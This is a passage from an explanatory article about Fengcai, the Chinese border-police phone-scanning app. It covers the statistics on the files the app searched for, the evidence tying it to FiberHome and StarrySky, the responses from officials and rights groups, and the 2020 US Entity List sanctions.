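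The study's best-known figure, 57 per cent, is the religious share of the files that turned up on people's phones, which were only 2 per cent of the 50,000 on the list. It counts files rather than people, and a single recitation of the Quran saved chapter by chapter makes 114 files. JingWang found about 570 religious files on 170 phones and about 90 violent files on 590 phones. A phone with a hit was therefore more likely to hold a gruesome video than a Quran recitation.

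The two samples are biased in different ways, so neither shows the make-up of the full list. VirusTotal's users submitted files to check them for malware, and most of those on Fengcai's list were terrorist material. In Urumqi, most of the files found on the police list were religious. The Urumqi sample is the better guide to what such an app would find on an ordinary Muslim's phone, because it consists of files that residents wanted to have. Even in a city with a large Muslim population, JingWang found listed files on only about one phone in 860. Exact matching and the notice about JingWang probably both contributed to that low rate. The notice had told residents to delete forbidden files or face up to ten days in detention.

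Human Rights Watch also stated that iTap received data from both JingWang and Fengcai. It could cite the table of search results as evidence for JingWang, but the only evidence it described for Fengcai is the shared hashes. These show that the police used the same list, but not that scan reports from the border reached Urumqi.

Residents of Xinjiang could face severe consequences for having such files. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from a camp in Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture shows that the authorities held about 10 per cent of them for downloading or sharing "violent and terrorist" media, or for being related to someone who had. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch that a 60-year-old cellmate had got six years in prison for sending his daughter a recording of an Islamic teaching, and that she had got three for passing it on to a friend. According to SBS, the journalists who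 examined Fengcai could not determine whether the police had detained or monitored any travellers because of its results.

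## Who made the app and how governments and companies responded

Journalists and analysts used names that programmers had left in Fengcai's code to trace the app to FiberHome, a large Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and less directly to its subsidiary StarrySky, which sells phone-searching equipment to police. Neither company is known to have commented publicly on the app.

### The names in the code

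Every Android app has a package name, an internal identifier that developers usually make by writing their web domain backwards. Fengcai's is com.fiberhome.wifiserver. The name appears in commands that Cure53 copied from the app, because Fengcai runs its helper programs from its private folder, which Android names after the package. The programmers also put much of their code in folders called "fenghuo", which is FiberHome's name in Chinese (烽火).

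These names are unlikely to have come in with code borrowed from another developer. A package name belongs to the whole app, and the fenghuo folders hold parts that somebody must have written for this job, such as the code that makes the phone forget the police Wi-Fi when an officer presses uninstall.

A developer could also have typed a competitor's name into the app, since it would never go through the Google Play store. But a hoaxer would have had to get the fake onto phones at Irkeshtam, where the police installed the app. The police and their supplier had no obvious reason to frame FiberHome in software that they expected to delete within the hour.

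The cryptographic key a developer uses to sign an APK would be better evidence. If the same key had signed both Fengcai and an app that FiberHome openly distributes, that would nearly settle who made Fengcai. Cure53 did not report comparing signing keys.

The evidence that StarrySky in particular made the app is weaker than the evidence for FiberHome. In the New York Times story that SBS reprinted, Raymond Zhong wrote that names in the source code "suggest" that a unit of FiberHome made the app, but he did not print the names. He identified the unit as Nanjing FiberHome StarrySky Communication Development. "Fenghuo" fits the parent and the subsidiary equally well, because StarrySky's Chinese name is Fenghuo Xingkong. Motherboard reported that the code also contains the names "CellHunter" and "MobileHunter". These sound like product names, but Motherboard did not match them to anything StarrySky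 sells.

StarrySky's business makes it the obvious candidate to have developed Fengcai, while its parent company, a cable manufacturer, has no clear reason to write such an app. In 2019, StarrySky's website offered "cellphone forensic equipment" that could extract, analyse and recover data from mobile phones. The company also advertised other products to help police collect and analyse data, and claimed to have signed agreements with security authorities across China. It wrote that its "smart policing" range was meant to make every criminal in the world easy to catch.

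Sources differ in how confidently they identify the developer. Motherboard called StarrySky the company "that developed the app", while the Guardian and CERT-EU wrote only of "a Chinese company". Zhong's "suggest" fits the published evidence best. Later sources that repeat the attribution add no evidence for it. *Nanjing FiberHome Starrysky Communication Development Co*, a profile by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, states as fact that StarrySky developed Fengcai. It also lists the parent company's other names as StarrySky's own, which suggests that the profile is based on public lists rather than an investigation of the app.

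### FiberHome and the missing paperwork

FiberHome makes optical cable and telecoms equipment in Wuhan, in central China, and the Chinese state owns part of it. Its *2020 年可持续发展报告* (2020 sustainability report) draws on both Chinese government guidance for centrally owned state enterprises and the Shanghai Stock Exchange's disclosure rules for listed companies.

State ownership is weak evidence that the government ordered the app. Chinese police also buy from private firms, and CERT-EU gave the example of SenseNets, which specialises in face recognition and crowd analysis. The evidence that the police used Fengcai comes from the border searches.

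Nobody has published a contract, tender or invoice for Fengcai, and no known document names the agency that ordered it. The buyer could have been the Xinjiang police, the police of Kizilsu, the prefecture that includes Irkeshtam, or the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of China's police and could have bought it for use in several regions. The file list is slight evidence for a buyer above the local level, because nearly all of the Urumqi police's list is also in Fengcai and somebody must have distributed it to both places. However, the agency that supplied the list may not have paid for the app.

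### What Chinese officials said

The newsrooms asked for comment before they published. The New York Times faxed the Ministry of Public Security and the Xinjiang government, and neither responded. FiberHome and StarrySky did not respond to the Times, and StarrySky did not respond to Motherboard.

On 3 July 2019, the day after publication, CNN asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the app. The ministry replied that it had "never heard of" it. This is the only known official comment on Fengcai. CNN did not say whether it asked at the ministry's daily press conference, and no official transcript of the answer is known. The ministry's transcript for the following day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on July 4, 2019* (2019), has no question about the app.

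The Foreign Ministry's reply was not a denial. The ministry does not run border posts, so its officials may really not have known what software the police used at a remote one. They could have found out afterwards, but they are not known to have commented again.

Beijing has not defended Fengcai, but officials' general statements about Xinjiang are the best guide to how it might. The government blames Islamic extremism and Uyghur separatism for deadly attacks on Chinese targets. It has also said that terrorist groups use Central Asian countries as staging grounds for attacks in China. If that is right, it is sensible to check people arriving by road from Kyrgyzstan and to search their phones.

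Chinese officials present their policy in Xinjiang as a nonlethal way of fighting terrorism, and according to Osborne and Cutler the government had credited high-tech surveillance with improving security there. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2019* (2019), Geng said that the measures in Xinjiang aimed to prevent extremism and terrorism at their root, were consistent with Chinese law and international practice, and had the wide support of the region's 25 million people.

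This argument is strongest as a defence of searching for terrorist files. It is a much weaker justification for copying the messages and contacts of every traveller, including those whose phones held nothing on the list. The search was also easy to evade. Travel agents in Kyrgyzstan were warning customers about it, so a competent militant could have wiped his phone before reaching the border. Officials could answer this objection by showing that the checks had caught people, but they are not known to have published any results.

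### The objections of rights groups

Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch disputed that the searches had a proper legal basis. She told Motherboard that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism very broadly, and that people can be charged merely for possessing "items that advocate terrorism", which are not clearly defined. If she is right, Geng's assurance that the measures comply with Chinese law is of little use to travellers, who cannot know before reaching the border which files are illegal.

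Wang also said that the government often treats peaceful religious activity as terrorism, in law and in practice. The file list includes recitations of the Quran, which supports her claim. The Foreign Ministry applies the terrorist label just as broadly in politics. At the press conference on 4 July 2019, Geng called Dolkun Isa, the head of the World Uyghur Congress, "a complete terrorist". Isa was a German citizen who had just met the American ambassador to Germany. The Urumqi police's list of "violent and terrorist" files included material involving his organisation, so the police and the diplomats seem to have been using the same broad definition.

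Wang also raised a non-legal objection. She called privacy a "gateway right", meaning that people who lose it become afraid to practise their religion or to speak or even think freely. This describes residents of Xinjiang better than tourists, who can go home. Traders who cross the border every month and Uyghurs with relatives on both sides fall somewhere between those two groups.

Amnesty International's China researcher, Patrick Poon, said it was "pretty alarming" that even foreigners and tourists were subject to such surveillance. Edin Omanovic of the London campaign group Privacy International said the searches were alarming because people in China can be sent to a detention camp for downloading the wrong app or article. He added that modern extraction systems build a detailed but flawed picture of people's lives, partly from data they believe they have deleted. That is true of phone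 forensics in general, and StarrySky advertised equipment for recovering data, but neither published analysis of Fengcai found that it could restore deleted messages.

Omanovic also told Motherboard that governments increasingly treat borders as "law-free zones", and that Western democracies intent on similar surveillance should look at Xinjiang and ask whether this is the model they want. He did not name a country or a system, which makes the comparison hard to test. Silicon UK's report on the app gave the example of US customs officials, who can demand that travellers unlock their phones for inspection.

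One of the travellers whose phones had been searched told Osborne and Cutler that the officials had also asked him and everyone else at the checkpoint for their PINs. He disliked the search but had expected something like it in China, and he kept using the phone because there was so much open surveillance around him anyway. "If they were doing it in my home country I would be aghast," he said. Omanovic worries that travellers will come to expect such searches everywhere.

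### Warnings and antivirus detection

CERT-EU issued its memo on 5 July 2019, three days after the story broke, and marked it for unrestricted distribution. It judged the searches consistent with China's domestic surveillance strategy, except that they now affected foreign visitors. It listed them alongside other recent measures, such as facial recognition in Beijing and the blocking of Wikipedia in every language. The memo contains no advice for EU staff on what to do with their phones.

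CERT-EU wrote in its memo that nobody knew whether the app stayed active after the first extraction, but the New York Times had answered that question three days earlier.

Several antivirus companies updated their products to flag Fengcai as malware, according to a note Motherboard added to its article without naming them. The updates would help a traveller who came home with the app still installed. They would have been less useful at the border, where an officer holding the unlocked phone could dismiss a warning or switch off the antivirus program. The developer might also have avoided detection by altering the app, depending on how each product recognised it.

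The Guardian, New York Times and Motherboard articles do not mention any change in governments' official travel advice, and neither does CERT-EU's memo.

On 10 July 2019, 22 countries sent a letter to the UN Human Rights Council criticising China's policy in Xinjiang. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on July 11, 2019* (2019), Geng accused them of smearing China "in total disregard of the truth". The reporter who raised the letter described it as criticism of Xinjiang policy generally and did not mention phone searches.

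### The US Entity List

The United States went beyond criticism by restricting exports, though it never publicly tied the restrictions to the app. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 parties to its Entity List over Xinjiang. Nobody may export American goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on this list without a licence. The 28 included the region's Public Security Bureau, the police bureau of Kizilsu (Irkeshtam's prefecture), and the surveillance companies Hikvision and SenseTime.

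China formally protested. Geng called the human rights issue in Xinjiang "non-existent", said the restrictions interfered in China's internal affairs and urged the United States to withdraw them.

FiberHome and StarrySky were not in that round, although the press had linked them to Fengcai three months earlier. The Commerce Department announced their addition, along with that of seven other organisations, on 22 May 2020. It took effect on 5 June, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official gazette.

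A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments decides which organisations go on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. This is a much lower standard than proof in court, and the committee does not have to publish the facts.

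The committee found that two of the nine organisations, a forensic institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a textile company, were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests. It found that the other seven, FiberHome, StarrySky and five other technology companies, were "enabling" such activities. It gave the same explanation for all nine, saying they had been implicated in abuses during a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, forced labour and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

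The rule does not mention Fengcai, phone searches or the border. The sentence that covers FiberHome and StarrySky also covers a textile company, so its wording does not show what either of the two had done. The listing is therefore not independent evidence that StarrySky made the app.

The reporting on Fengcai may still have contributed to the committee's decision. Cure53's audit was paid for by the Open Technology Fund, which the US government funded, so American officials had easy access to the findings. The committee also named StarrySky separately from its parent. But StarrySky advertised its police work openly, and the committee could have had other information about the company.

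### What the listing changed

Anyone sending FiberHome or StarrySky an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. They decide case by case only for a few categories, such as consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The requirement applies even if one of the two companies is only an intermediary in the deal, but it does not prohibit buying from them.

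Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department adds Fiberhome to Entity List* (2020) said the listing shut FiberHome off from its American suppliers. FiberHome was the third Chinese maker of communications technology on the list, after ZTE and Huawei, but the United States had listed those two for allegedly breaking its export bans. NeoPhotonics, a Californian maker of lasers and modules for high-speed networks, supplied FiberHome. It acknowledged that the listing could restrict its exports to FiberHome but kept its financial forecast for the quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *NeoPhotonics reaffirms Q2 guidance despite US export restrictions* (2020).

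The United States had just tightened its controls on Huawei to cover more goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this expansion did not apply to the newly listed organisations, which included FiberHome.

These restrictions probably hurt FiberHome's network business more than StarrySky's police business. Optical networks need lasers and other components that American companies were supplying. An app like Fengcai needs programmers and an ordinary Android phone, and its customers are in China.

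Both companies are presumably still on the list in 2026. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, and no removal of either company is known. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which last reviewed parts of its StarrySky profile in March 2025, records the 2020 listing and no removal. According to the profile, the Centre has never asked StarrySky to respond to the allegations.

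FiberHome remains in business. In April 2025 it published its latest known environmental, social and governance report, which has sections on business ethics and information security. FiberHome (2025) gives the company's address as 6 Gaoxin Fourth Road, Wuhan, which is also the first address in its Entity List entry.
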